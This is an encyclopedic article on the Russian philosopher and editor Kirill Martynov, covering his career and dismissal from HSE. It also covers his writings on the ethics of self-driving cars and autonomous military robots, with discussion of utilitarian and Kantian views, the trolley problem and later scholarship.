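# Kirill Martynov on the ethics of artificial intelligence

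## Who Martynov is and where he has spoken about AI

Kirill Martynov (born 1981) is a Russian philosopher and journalist. He taught philosophy at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, from 2007 to 2020. Since 2022 he has edited *Novaya Gazeta Europe*, a Russian newspaper in exile. Between about 2016 and 2019 he lectured and wrote on the ethics of autonomous machines, meaning machines that choose their actions in a complex environment without a person deciding each one. His main examples are self-driving cars and military robots. His known work on the subject consists of one lecture, one short essay and one scholarly article.

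### Career

Martynov graduated in philosophy from Moscow State University in 2003 and took a doctorate with a thesis on the analytic philosophy of mind. In *Russian editor and philosopher Kirill Martinov*, a 2023 interview in the Norwegian university newspaper Universitetsavisa, he recalled that the subject was not popular in Russia then. He called the American philosopher Daniel Dennett the hero of the thesis. Dennett held that minds are wholly physical, which leaves open the possibility of a thinking machine. It is hard to tell whether Dennett shaped Martynov's later views on robots, and Martynov's later work draws mostly on moral philosophy.

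At HSE his teaching moved to politics. He told Universitetsavisa that his courses there dealt mostly with equality, democracy and justice, through twentieth-century authors such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick, so the ethics of machines was a sideline for him. His focus on political philosophy may explain why his one scholarly article on robots ends up raising concerns about war and policing.

From 2014, Martynov also worked as politics editor of *Novaya Gazeta*, the Moscow opposition newspaper whose editor-in-chief, Dmitry Muratov, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. *Kirill Martynov*, a short biography from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists him as Muratov's deputy from 2017. Sched's conference biography, also titled *Kirill Martynov*, lists him as first deputy from 2019. Both dates can be right if he was promoted from deputy to first deputy in 2019.

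HSE ended his employment in August 2020, and he and the university disagree about why. The official reason in his case was a cut in the number of philosophy courses. The Village, a Moscow magazine, reported that HSE gave a "reorganisation" as its reason for not renewing contracts and denied keeping blacklists. Bloomberg's *Putin Critics Ousted From Elite University Set Up ‘Free’ Rival* (2020) reports that university officials also denied any political motive.

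Martynov gave Universitetsavisa a different account. He said he had posted speeches by Vladimir Putin on his Facebook page with his own comments. The administration accused him of breaking ethical rules and told him to delete the posts or remove every link to the university from the page. He complied. Some months later, during a Zoom conference, he learned by email that his job was over, and ten colleagues got the same news.

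Martynov is the only witness to that exchange who has given a public account, but the circumstances support it. Bloomberg reported that HSE had that year barred staff and students from voicing political views in ways that might reflect on the university. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) counted 28 employees dismissed in 2020, including two law professors who had objected to changes in the Russian constitution. It is Martynov's own newspaper and hardly neutral, but Bloomberg also reported several dozen departures and described the case of one of the two professors, Elena Lukyanova. As for the official reason, Martynov said in September 2020 that many students had been choosing his philosophy course, though a university can still cut a popular course. He also conceded to Bozhovich (2020), in *Why do professors leave the Higher School of Economics*, that he was no great researcher and that HSE could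 have dismissed him for publishing too little. This helps explain why he has produced so little scholarly work on machines, despite teaching philosophy at HSE for thirteen years.

Within weeks he founded the Free University with Lukyanova and the philosophy teachers Viktor and Yulia Gorbatov. The philologist Hasan Huseynov joined them. Classes were free and online, in groups of no more than fifteen. The founders expected never to get a state licence, so they legally ran the classes as private seminars. Bloomberg counted 5,500 applicants and around 500 students in the first month. By Martynov's count in 2023, more than 10,000 students had taken courses and up to 200 teachers belonged to the community. That spring the Russian authorities declared the university an "undesirable organisation", which means students inside Russia can be prosecuted for attending a lecture.

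In his interview with Bozhovich, he also complained that HSE's electronic reporting and grading systems existed to tighten control over teachers and did little for study. But he did not agree that technology enslaves people more than it frees them. When the pandemic moved teaching onto Zoom, he said, managers did not know how to manage it, and teachers who were not afraid of computers had never been so free. These remarks are about administrative software and video calls and have no direct bearing on machines that make their own decisions.

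Martynov gave his last lecture in Russia two days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The scheduled topic was Kant's ethics, and he took every example from the war. He told Universitetsavisa that someone in the administration reported him and that the university, where he taught part-time, dismissed him the day after the lecture. He left the country within days. *Novaya Gazeta* closed in Moscow on 28 March. He and his colleagues began planning its successor the same day, and from Riga they opened a Telegram channel on 7 April and a website soon after. By 2023 he was saying that he was losing the idea of himself as an academic philosopher, because the problems he faced were no longer philosophical.

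### Lectures and writings on AI

All three known pieces date from his years at HSE.

- The lecture "Ethics 2.0: Why Machines Should Learn to Make Difficult Decisions", from a technology ethics conference of the Future Foundation. HSE's *Ethics 2.0* is an English extract of four paragraphs, under the misspelt name "Martyonov". The extract has no date, but Martynov discusses Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus* in it, and the English edition of that book came out in 2016. For the full text HSE refers readers to the website of T&P (*Teorii i praktiki*, a Russian educational project). No copy of it has come to light.
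- A short essay on where philosophy was heading in 2017. It belongs to a New Year series in which HSE asked its experts to forecast their fields, so he probably wrote it at the end of 2016. It runs to about 400 words and survives whole. The signature is that of an associate professor at the School of Philosophy, Martynov's post at the time, and the essay shares its subject and some of its wording with the lecture. The attribution to him rests on that match.
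- A sixteen-page article in Russian, Martynov's *Этика автономных машин* (2019), whose full title means "The Ethics of Autonomous Machines: Deontology and Military Robots". It appeared in the third issue for 2019 of *Logos*, a Russian philosophy journal. HSE's catalogue of publications has an English abstract and a link to the full text.

No AI course by Martynov has turned up at HSE, nor has a talk on AI for Postnauka, a Russian platform for popular science lectures, or a column on AI in either newspaper. But a politics editor writes a great deal, and the archives of *Novaya Gazeta* or HSE's old course pages may well contain something on AI.

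In 2024 the Free University taught a course that covered AI ethics, *Введение в классическую и цифровую этику* ("Introduction to Classical and Digital Ethics"). It had ten lectures, each with a seminar. Five lectures covered classical theories, and the other five covered privacy, whether a machine can be moral, how large language models work, how theories of consciousness might apply to AI, and the fate of the Enlightenment in a digital society. Martynov helped to found the university and still held a minor teaching position there in 2023, but the course cannot be attributed to him because the syllabus does not list a lecturer.

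No substantial statement by Martynov about AI from 2020 to December 2026 has been found, although he comments on the week's news for his newspaper every Saturday. A typical instalment, *Как блокируют Telegram, что с сыном Кадырова, почему мычит Центробанк* (Martynov, 2026), covers the blocking of the Telegram messenger in Russia, the son of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, and the Central Bank.

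### The ethical terms

Martynov uses a few terms from moral philosophy in his arguments about machines, and an everyday example can introduce them. Anna has promised her neighbour that she will stay in on Saturday and look after his dog. On Saturday morning, three friends invite her to the lake. If she goes, the dog will be alone for ten hours.

*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the doctrine its classic form, would have Anna add up the pleasures and subtract the pains. If the outing gives each of the four people 2 units of pleasure and a day alone causes the dog 5 units of pain, the balance is +3, and Anna should go. If there is also an even chance that the neighbour finds out and suffers 10 units of distress, the expected distress is 5, the balance falls to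 −2, and Anna should stay. Nobody has such numbers in real life. The example only illustrates the method, in which the answer depends on the facts and the probabilities and can change with them.

The Free University course also covers two later versions. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, so a small amount of a higher pleasure might outweigh a great deal of a lower one. Peter Singer, in the version on the syllabus, counts the satisfaction of preferences instead of pleasure. All of these versions can include the dog's suffering in the sum, because the theory counts whatever is good or bad for a creature that can feel.

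*Deontology* is the view that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. Its main representative is the eighteenth-century German philosopher Kant, who asked what rule a person is acting on and whether everyone could act on it. Anna's rule would be something like "I make promises and break them when something nicer turns up". If everybody lived by that rule, nobody would believe promises and there would be none left to break, so she may not act on it. Kant also held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, which Anna would do if she accepted her neighbour's trust and then went to the lake. The amount of pleasure the trip would bring is irrelevant, even if ten friends were going.

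Both theories have a familiar difficulty. If the neighbour is certain never to find out, the first calculation still holds and the utilitarian has to approve of breaking the promise, which strikes many people as wrong. Some utilitarians answer that people who habitually keep their promises produce more good over a lifetime than people who calculate each time. The deontologist has difficulty when the friend on the phone wants a lift to hospital instead of a day at the lake, because a rule that kept Anna at home with the dog would be cruel. The usual reply is that there are several duties, and that the duty to help in an emergency outweighs a promise about a dog, but this requires an account of how to weigh them.

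Anna is a *moral agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible. She can see that she ought to stay, and the neighbour can fairly blame her if she doesn't. The dog is an *object of moral concern*, a being whose treatment matters morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. If it chews the sofa out of boredom, people wouldn't normally think it has done something wicked. The neighbour, like most adults, is both a moral agent and an object of moral concern.

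Now suppose Anna goes to the lake and leaves an automatic feeder to feed the dog. The feeder jams and the dog goes hungry. The feeder is neither a moral agent nor an object of moral concern. The blame goes to Anna, who relied on it, or perhaps to the manufacturer.

Good behaviour alone may not be enough for a machine to bear some of the blame. Kant distinguished acts that conform to duty from acts done because they are a duty. If Anna stays at home only for fear of discovery, she does the right thing but earns no moral credit. The Free University course has two methods for deciding whether a machine is moral, and they follow a similar division. One is to watch its outward behaviour and the other is to analyse its internal structure. A car that reliably brakes for pedestrians might pass by the first method. The result of the second would depend on what happens inside the car when it brakes,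 and a Kantian would want to find something there that amounts to acting for a reason. A self-driving car is a harder case than the feeder because it has to choose between courses of action in situations that its makers did not individually foresee, and people can die as a result.

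## Around 2016: machine ethics as an engineering problem

### The "Ethics 2.0" lecture

Martynov probably gave the lecture in late 2016. HSE's web pages are numbered in sequence, and the number of the extract comes just before the numbers of pages from 26 December 2016.

He began by saying that a teenager with a phone can look up almost anything that human beings know, yet people behave as if this had always been so. They have plenty of ideas about future technology, but in his view they take them from mass culture. He had googled "war machines" and got more than 60 million results, which he connected with people's habit of going back to *Terminator*, the film in which robots make war on humanity. People had since added a second story, in which machines take all the jobs. He said both stories distract people from the real problems.

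The number of search results is weak evidence, because "war machines" also covers tanks and siege engines. Martynov also does not argue in the extract that mass unemployment is unlikely. He only ranks it below a risk he takes from *Homo Deus*, a book about the future of humanity by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Until now, all the actors in history have been people, who fought the wars, cast the votes and ran the economy. As Martynov reports Harari's thesis, people will lose their uniqueness as subjects, along with the belief that only a person can be one. Other systems will make decisions and act alongside them, which will change society. Martynov called this a real risk, far more serious than "primitive fantasies" about a war with machines.

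He doesn't explain in the extract what would go wrong. Perhaps the problem is that much of social life assumes a person behind each act. A court looks for someone to punish, and an election counts the wishes of voters, so a machine that acts without being a person fits neither. But if that is the worry, the stories he dismissed are closer to it than he allowed. Soldiers and economic agents are two of his three examples of human actors, and if machines took over those roles, there could well be both war machines and lost jobs. The main difference is that Harari's future requires only that people hand over decisions, not that robots be hostile.

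Neither the lecture extract nor the essay on philosophy in 2017 covers who should be held responsible for the harm algorithms do, or whether algorithms treat some groups worse than others. Martynov may have discussed these questions in the rest of the lecture, but there are no grounds for crediting him with a view on bias or on responsibility for civilian algorithms in this period.

### The essay on philosophy in 2017

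Judging by its title, the lecture was meant to explain why machines should learn to make difficult decisions, but the extract ends before Martynov gives a reason. The essay, which HSE printed without a name, does give one. Other entries in the same series, HSE's *What to Expect in 2017* (2016), are dated 26 December 2016, so the essay and the lecture seem to come from about the same time. Martynov's later article, *Этика автономных машин*, also deals with Kantian ethics and robots, which is some further support for attributing the essay to him. A colleague could have shared these interests, so everything below about the essay applies to Martynov only if he wrote it.

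Martynov argues that ethics has become an engineering problem. Philosophers used to discuss ethical concepts as a matter of personal principles and self-knowledge, he writes, but engineers are now building machines that make decisions in the real world, and somebody has to decide which principles go into them. His example is the self-driving car. Such cars may well turn out safer than ordinary ones, but emergencies will still happen occasionally, and the car will have to do something. What it ought to do depends on the facts and on the ethical theory, and Kant's ethics may give a different answer from Bentham's utilitarianism.

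Martynov concludes that customers will soon be able to choose the ethical system of the robots they use, which will make ethics a market product. He also concludes that designing ethics for robots gives people a powerful tool for exploring their own views on good and evil. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a programmer has to write down priorities in advance and can't swerve on instinct and think about it afterwards, as a human driver can.

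The first step of this argument is the strongest. Even a car that always brakes in a straight line follows a policy, and that policy affects who bears the danger, whether or not anyone at the company has studied moral philosophy. But it doesn't follow that engineers must choose between whole ethical theories, since they might only need to make narrower decisions, such as how fast a car may pass a school.

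### The car, the pedestrian and the passengers

In Martynov's example, a car can either keep to its route, with an 80% probability of killing a pedestrian who has broken the rules, or take a 30% risk of severely injuring its innocent passengers. He writes that a utilitarian car should "definitely" risk the passengers. But he doesn't say how many passengers there are or how much weight to give an injury, and a utilitarian calculation requires both.

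The following illustrative calculation, which is not from the essay, counts a death as 1 and a severe injury as 0.5, and assumes that a failed swerve injures everyone in the car. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for staying on course and 0.3 × 0.5 × *n* = 0.15*n* for swerving with *n* passengers. The last column of the table gives the injury weight at which the two options have equal expected harm.

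| Passengers | Cost of swerving | Cost of staying | Better option | Break-even weight of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.8 | Swerve | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | Swerve | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.8 | Swerve | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | Swerve | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.8 | Stay | 0.44 |

With one or two passengers, Martynov is right on almost any view, because the car should stay on course only if a severe injury is worse than death. With five, the answer depends on how much weight an injury gets. If it counts as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the expected harm from swerving rises to 0.9 and the car should stay on course. With six, it should do so even at 0.5. Martynov's "definitely" is therefore justified for most private cars but not for a minibus.

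The pedestrian's offence does not count in this calculation. A utilitarian could count it indirectly, since people might step into the road more often if they knew that cars would always swerve. For a deontologist it could matter in itself, but Martynov says only that other ethical systems offer other options. A strict rule against injuring the innocent would keep the car on course, while one against killing would require it to swerve. Both rules are also hard to apply when harm is only possible. Every car journey carries some risk of killing somebody, so a rule that forbade all such risks would forbid driving, and a Kantian engineer would have to decide how much risk to allow.

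Martynov adds that the variables in such dilemmas are infinite and that robots will need the correct answer for each set of conditions. No programmer can list infinitely many answers, so the program would need a general procedure. Much of the ethical disagreement would then be about the numbers in that procedure, such as the 0.5.

### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

His case is a variant of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, usually five. Someone can throw a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. A utilitarian would normally throw the switch, while someone who believes one must never kill would not. Russia's AI Ethics Commission, which issues recommendations for developers, observes in *Подходы к проблеме вагонетки* (2023), or "Approaches to the Trolley Problem", that with driverless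 cars the developer of the algorithm sets the switch in advance. Martynov's version is more realistic than the original in one respect, because he gives the outcomes probabilities.

For more on how such programming works he sent readers to the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. It shows visitors a series of emergencies, each with two possible outcomes, and asks what the driverless car should do. In a typical pair, the car either hits people on a crossing or endangers those inside it. The researchers varied nine factors:

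- people or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- people crossing legally or illegally
- fit or overweight people
- high or low social status

Some characters had further traits, such as being pregnant, a doctor or a criminal.

The site collected more than 40 million answers from millions of users in 233 countries and territories. According to the Russian commission, participants preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They spared babies most often and cats least. Most also favoured pedestrians over passengers and the law-abiding over offenders. In its 2018 analysis, the team also reported cultural differences in the answers.

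These results came after the essay, but they bear on its claim that machine ethics can teach people about their own values. The experiment revealed preferences on a huge scale but could not show that they are right, and few people would want a car that checks a pedestrian's social status. The results don't settle Martynov's own case, because his pedestrian gains from the preference for pedestrians but loses from the preference for people who obey the law. The nine factors also left out the probability and severity of the harm, which decide the utilitarian sum.

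### Do such dilemmas matter on the road?

Liliya Zemnukhova, a sociologist at the European University at St Petersburg, thinks that the trolley problem has narrowed the debate. For *How Ethical Issues are Dealt with in the Russian Public Discourse on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), she studied Russian media reports and public interviews. Nearly every report on the ethics of driverless cars contained an emotional reference to some form of the dilemma. One 2015 headline referred to programming driverless vehicles to kill. Martynov makes a very similar statement in his essay, "we actually programme our robots to kill", which is odd because he had complained about *Terminator*. The statement also misdescribes his example, in which nobody intends to kill and the car has to choose between two risks.

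Zemnukhova argues that the Moral Machine can shift responsibility from developers to the users who answer its questions. Zemnukhova also objects that it rests on the idea that an ethical decision can be computed from many people's choices, which leaves out other approaches. A further criticism is that when journalists repeat the results uncritically, the public comes to see the ethics of driverless cars as a set of puzzles without solutions.

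Her own material includes a more ordinary problem. During a filmed test ride in 2018, a self-driving car made by the Russian technology company Yandex came up behind a vehicle parked with its hazard lights on. The road had a single lane and a solid line, so the car could not pass without breaking the traffic rules, and it stopped. The test driver took over, drove round the vehicle illegally and gave control back. Human drivers make such informal exceptions every day. A designer has to decide which of them a machine may copy, and this can be hard even when no lives are at stake.

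Developers often reply that a good driverless car should never have to choose whom to hit. Boris Yangel, an engineer at Yandex, gave three reasons for leaving the dilemmas aside: traffic rules already require drivers to brake in an emergency, something must have gone badly wrong before a car faces such a choice, and these situations are too rare to provide enough data to train a reliable model. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, likewise held that the answer is almost always to brake, and that a car in this position has usually made a mistake a few seconds earlier.

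Yangel's point about data is the strongest objection to Martynov's example. The car has to estimate the 80% and the 30%, and if its estimates are poor, an exact moral calculation based on them is worth little. In the best-known fatal accident, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the press reported a software fault as the cause. Better software might have saved her, whatever ethical theory the company preferred.

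The developers do not all agree, however. Yuri Minkin of the Russian company Cognitive Technologies also expected moral dilemmas to be extremely rare, but said that the car should then minimise the damage, which again requires assigning weights to different harms. He admitted that measuring damage was a delicate matter. Ivan Deylid, who heads software development for driverless vehicles at Innopolis University in Tatarstan, remarked that a developer can create the trolley problem artificially by shrinking the safety zone or raising the speed. But someone has to choose the speed and the safety zone in every car, and a slower car protects pedestrians but makes its passengers' journeys longer. The American researcher Noah Goodall therefore sees the larger ethical problem in how a car distributes ordinary risks among road users. This supports Martynov's general claim that ethics has become an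 engineering problem, although his example does not represent most of that problem well.

### Rules in Germany and Russia

Germany's transport minister convened an ethics commission on automated driving, which first met on 30 September 2016, about three months before the essay. Its 2017 recommendations made the safety of road users the main goal and put people ahead of animals and property. The commission held that nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way beyond ethical dispute, because the choice depends too much on the situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of those involved. It said cars should still minimise the risk to others, especially pedestrians, without discriminating between people. It also said that responsibility for an accident might fall on manufacturers and operators, but also on officials and politicians. Zemnukhova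 considers this part of the recommendations the least developed.

The Russian commission went further in 2023. After interviewing developers, it concluded that the question of whose life is worth more does not arise in practice, and that all lives have equal value. It recommended that developers not build in ethical choices about harm, or allow the system to assess the risks of harm and pick the action with the mildest consequences. Instead, they should prevent emergencies by setting limits on speed, distance and visibility that suit the weather and the road. The car should follow traffic rules but may break them in cases of extreme necessity to avoid a collision.

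This would give Martynov's car unclear guidance. The car must avoid hitting a person, even if it has to cross a line on the road, which favours swerving. But it is not allowed to compare the danger to the pedestrian with the danger to the passengers, so it cannot tell whether swerving is the worse option. If it braked in its lane and could not stop in time, the pedestrian would bear the risk. The German advice gives a somewhat clearer answer. The doubts it raises are about weighing one life against another, whereas the choice in Martynov's example is between a probable death and a possible injury, and the instruction to minimise risk to pedestrians seems to favour swerving.

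### Ethics as a product

In 2020 Salimzhan Gafurov, who headed a driverless vehicle laboratory at Innopolis, also suggested that buyers could choose their car's ethics. Manufacturers could sell an "egoist car" and an "altruist car", or let the driver select a mode before each trip. He feared that people would reject driverless cars altogether if legislators imposed a common standard instead.

In a 2016 survey study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, respondents tended to support cars that follow utilitarian principles, but for themselves they would buy one that protected its passengers whatever happened to others. A free market would therefore probably favour passengers over Martynov's pedestrian, who has no say in the purchase. Still, Gafurov's fear gives a utilitarian some reason to allow the egoist car. If driverless cars prevent many accidents and people will buy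 only the self-protective kind, banning that kind could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The main weakness in Martynov's picture of ethics as a product is that he does not consider how one customer's choice affects everyone else on the road.

Little has happened so far to support his forecast of such a market. Gafurov's two cars were only a proposal, and the Russian recommendations of 2023 rule the choice out, though they are not legally binding. The business has also developed in a way that gives customers less choice. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and taxi passengers buy a ride in a car that someone else has programmed.

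Martynov was more accurate about the cars themselves. He wrote that the world was preparing for the first commercial self-driving cars, and they arrived within about four years. He also thought millions might be driving through cities in twenty years, around 2036. In 2025 the largest robotaxi fleets still had only thousands of cars, so reaching millions by then would require very fast growth.

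## 2019: military robots and the moral standing of machines

In *Этика автономных машин* (2019), Martynov turned from cars to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Opponents call them "killer robots", and some were already campaigning for a ban. Martynov asks how utilitarians and Kantians should view these weapons, and ends by worrying about how robots would change war itself. The account below relies only on the English abstract, which gives the steps of his argument but few of the reasons for them.

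Martynov argues that military robots will come because they give an army a critical advantage. A utilitarian may accept them if using them reduces the number of human victims. A Kantian will see a significant difference between a person deciding to kill another person and a machine deciding to do so, because ethics needs an ethical subject. Martynov places robots with animals as "borderline agents" on the edge of the moral community, which consists of all those who owe moral duties or are owed them. The greatest danger, he argues, is that robots would not need to kill anyone to win. A war without deaths could spread to civilians, have no reason to end, and come to look like police work. He concludes that the main problem with lethal autonomous weapons is their autonomy, not their lethality.

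### The military advantage

Martynov calls military robots an inevitable stage in the development of war. Presumably he has an arms race in mind, in which an army without robots would lose to an army with them, so each government has to build them even if all would prefer that nobody did. This argument depends heavily on robots giving a "critical" advantage. Governments have given up useful weapons before, as in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers under the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. But no country expected to lose a war because it lacked blinding lasers, and robots that react faster than people and never tire may be harder to give up.

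The prediction was already true in 2019 if weapons that work under human supervision count as autonomous. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Aron Dombrovszki (2021) sorts weapons by the human operator's role. Some need a person to carry out at least one step of an attack. Others can carry out every step alone while a person watches and can veto, such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harop drone. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition counts these supervised weapons as autonomous. Dombrovszki reserves the term for weapons with no human supervisor, which he thought nobody had yet developed.

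In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that autonomous robots had fought there and attacked living targets without an operator's involvement. Andrey and Kseniya Zilber (2025) cite the case in *Бесстрастный холоп* ("Impassive Serf"), an article on Kant and AI. The case supports Martynov's forecast that robots would reach the battlefield, but it does not show that they give a critical advantage, in the sense of deciding wars.

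The utilitarian argument for military robots holds only if they reduce harm overall, counting enemy soldiers and civilians as well as a country's own troops. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. The philosopher Susanne Burri has defended robot soldiers on the ground that they spare a country's own troops from bullets and the mental harm of combat. Ognjen Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, agrees and adds that killing often traumatises the killer, so it is kinder to leave it to a machine that feels nothing. But robots that saved a thousand attackers and killed two thousand more defenders would not meet the utilitarian condition.

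### A person's decision and a machine's

Suppose a soldier shoots and kills an enemy fighter, and in an otherwise identical case a robot does. A utilitarian who looks only at the result sees no difference, but a Kantian does, because the soldier could have tested his rule as Kant required and could have held his fire. If the robot can do neither, then in the second case nobody faced the question of whether this particular man should die.

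People rightly blame a person who lays a landmine for what it does. A commander who sends a robot also leaves the killing to a device, but the robot chooses among targets in situations that the commander may not have foreseen. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the resulting objection that when such a robot does wrong, there may be nobody to punish, because neither the programmers nor the commanders nor the machine would be morally responsible. Robert Sparrow, who developed the objection most fully, argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

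Burri replied that a programmer who hides the unpredictability of the software is reckless and remains responsible. Arandjelović objects that this changes the example, since a programmer who knows of the danger can foresee harm. He is right about the example, but Burri's reply is easy to repair. A commander who knows only that a robot sometimes does unexpected things is still reckless to use it near civilians. This leaves no one responsible for harm that nobody had reason to expect, but such accidents also happen in wars between human armies. Burri also suggested that people might hold the robot itself to account without making it suffer. Arandjelović answers that apology and remorse, like punishment, require the capacity to feel. His objection seems correct for any robot now in use.

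Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the Kantian point in 2015 with the case of a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war perfectly but does not see his victims' suffering as a reason to do anything. They argued that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be equally troubled by sending a robot. Dombrovszki thinks the argument would also condemn self-driving cars. Arandjelović doubts that ordinary soldiers do much better, because they leave the decision to fight to an institution with a poor moral record. Both replies overlook the fact that a soldier who obeys nearly every order can still refuse to take part in a massacre. A government has to take that possibility into account, which it need not do with a robot that only follows its program.

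Later Kantian work mostly supports Martynov here. *Кантианский взгляд на робоэтику* (2024), a Russian translation of Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker's article on a Kantian view of robot ethics, concludes that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency. The Zilbers explain why in more detail, arguing that AI does not set its own principles or have intentions, and that it cannot feel respect for duty, the one feeling Kant thought moral action requires. This is so even though AI has no body and so no temptations, and might be expected to follow duty more steadily than people do. A combat drone that kills a civilian it has classed as an enemy has only made an error, since it could not have acted on a personal grudge.

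In her commentary on Benossi and Bernecker, A. S. Zaikova (2024) remarks that writers on AI have shifted from autonomy of intention to technical autonomy. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law, so a fully autonomous being would know that it had duties. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it carries out its tasks without human intervention. A Kantian could state Martynov's complaint more exactly by saying that military robots have technical but not moral autonomy.

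Aleksei Antipov takes a different approach in *Искусственные моральные агенты* (2024), an article on deontology for artificial moral agents. He is more interested in whether a machine behaves morally than in what goes on inside it. He thinks deontology suits programmers better than utilitarianism because it works with general rules and does not require them to measure the good. He admits that the rules are hard to write. A program has to forbid "I want to enslave James", even though it cannot turn a statement about one man into a rule for everybody. "I want to be a taxi driver" is harmless, although it fails if everybody does it. He proposes checking the result with a moral Turing test, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and try to tell which is which. Judges could not tell apart the soldier and the robot who fired the same shot, so the test cannot capture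 the difference that Martynov wants to explain.

### Robots and animals

Martynov turns to the debate on animal rights to see how Kant's ethics deals with beings that are not persons. Kant held that people have only indirect duties regarding animals, which they owe to humanity, in themselves and in others, and not to the animals. Animals lack reason, so in his view they can have neither duties nor claims on anyone. He still condemned cruelty. He told his students that a man who has his faithful old dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep does the dog no injustice, but damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to other people. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he described avoiding cruelty to animals as a duty to oneself, because cruelty dulls the sympathy with suffering that helps people treat one another morally.

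Many readers think this is the wrong reason. Hurting a dog seems bad because it hurts the dog. If a pill kept cruel people gentle towards other people, Kant would have little reason left to object to their cruelty to animals, while a utilitarian's objection would not change.

This weakness becomes an advantage with robots, because an argument that doesn't rely on the dog's pain can apply to a thing that feels none. Kant extended it to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature. A soldier who tormented a whimpering, dog-shaped robot for fun might well become crueller, but one who blew up a driverless tank probably would not. How much protection the argument gives a robot thus depends on how the robot looks and how people react to it, which is a matter for psychologists. The main moral problem with military robots is what they do to people. Antipov's discussion contains a better parallel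 to Kant's worry. He fears that people who leave moral decisions to AI may lose their sense of responsibility, just as pilots and doctors can lose skills that they leave to automatic systems. An officer's duty to keep deciding for himself would then concern the robot but be owed to human beings.

The comparison with animals also helps to explain who is responsible for a robot's actions. If a dog bites someone, the owner who let it loose is held responsible, not the dog. A commander could be held responsible for a robot on the same principle, even though neither the dog nor the robot is a moral agent.

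As a description of what robots are, though, "borderline agents" covers two different cases. A dog can suffer, which is why most people treat it as an object of moral concern. Nothing suggests that the military robots of 2019 could suffer, and they come near the moral community only because they do a job that otherwise belongs to a morally responsible person. A utilitarian would therefore include the dog in that community but not the robot. Only a theory that starts from reason, as Kant's does, would group the two together, and Martynov's abstract does not commit him to the view that anyone should care about a robot for its own sake. Antipov, however, sees a risk that calling machines moral agents would oblige people to take their interests seriously.

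The Zilbers put robots in a different category from animals. In Kant's philosophy of law, human beings have both rights and duties, and animals have neither. Kant also describes a category of beings with duties but no rights, with serfs and slaves as his examples, and the Zilbers place AI there. This lets people compel robots without considering what robots want in return. But a serf understands his orders, and the Zilbers themselves deny that AI has will or consciousness. A robot's "duties" would then be requirements on those who build and command it, much as a car's owner has a duty to keep its brakes working. On this point Martynov's comparison with animals seems better.

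### A war without deaths

In the boldest part of the article, Martynov hypothesizes that robots would not need to kill anyone to defeat the enemy. He gives no reason in the abstract, but one possible reason is that a robot has no life to protect. Soldiers often shoot because the other side may shoot first, but a robot could walk up to an armed man and disarm him. Enough such robots might seize a country's bridges, power stations and ministries without any deaths.

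He then argues that if no one dies, there is no reason to spare non-combatants from these operations or to seek peace. The laws of war protect civilians from attack largely because attacks kill people. If an operation only searches, disarms or detains people, a commander may see no reason to limit it to those in uniform. Governments also tend to make peace when their losses become too heavy to bear or to explain at home. With no losses, the winner can leave its robots in place for years. By then the robots are working as police do, among civilians and against individuals, with no end in view.

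"No reason" is too strong as a moral claim. Locking up a town wrongs its inhabitants even if they all survive, because it violates Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. The claim is more plausible as a prediction about governments, though occupations still cost money and the occupied can strike or sabotage. Robots known never to kill also probably could not control a hostile city for long. People would learn to ignore or break them, and the occupier would be tempted to give them lethal weapons.

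Arandjelović starts from almost the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. He too says that killer robots might not kill. Because research is open and states spy on each other, several powers would soon have comparable robots, and a battle between two robot armies would achieve very little. If only one side had them, it would be irrational for the weaker state to fight, so it would submit, and the people who would have died in the war would live. He concedes that an unresisted occupation is undesirable, but points out that the weaker side would have been occupied anyway, after many deaths. He adds that fear for its reputation would usually stop a strong state from taking over a weak one.

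The weak point in his comparison is that it holds the number of conquests fixed. A government that can take over its neighbour without losing a soldier may do so even if it would never have risked a war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that concern for reputation doesn't reliably prevent this. Dombrovszki, drawing on earlier work by Strawser, replies to the general worry about easier wars that cannon, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave one side a temporary advantage. On this view, anyone who rejects robots for that reason should reject all new weapons, including defensive ones. But an army with cannon still had to risk its own men. That risk is one of the main things that has made governments hesitate to go to war, and robots might remove almost all of it.

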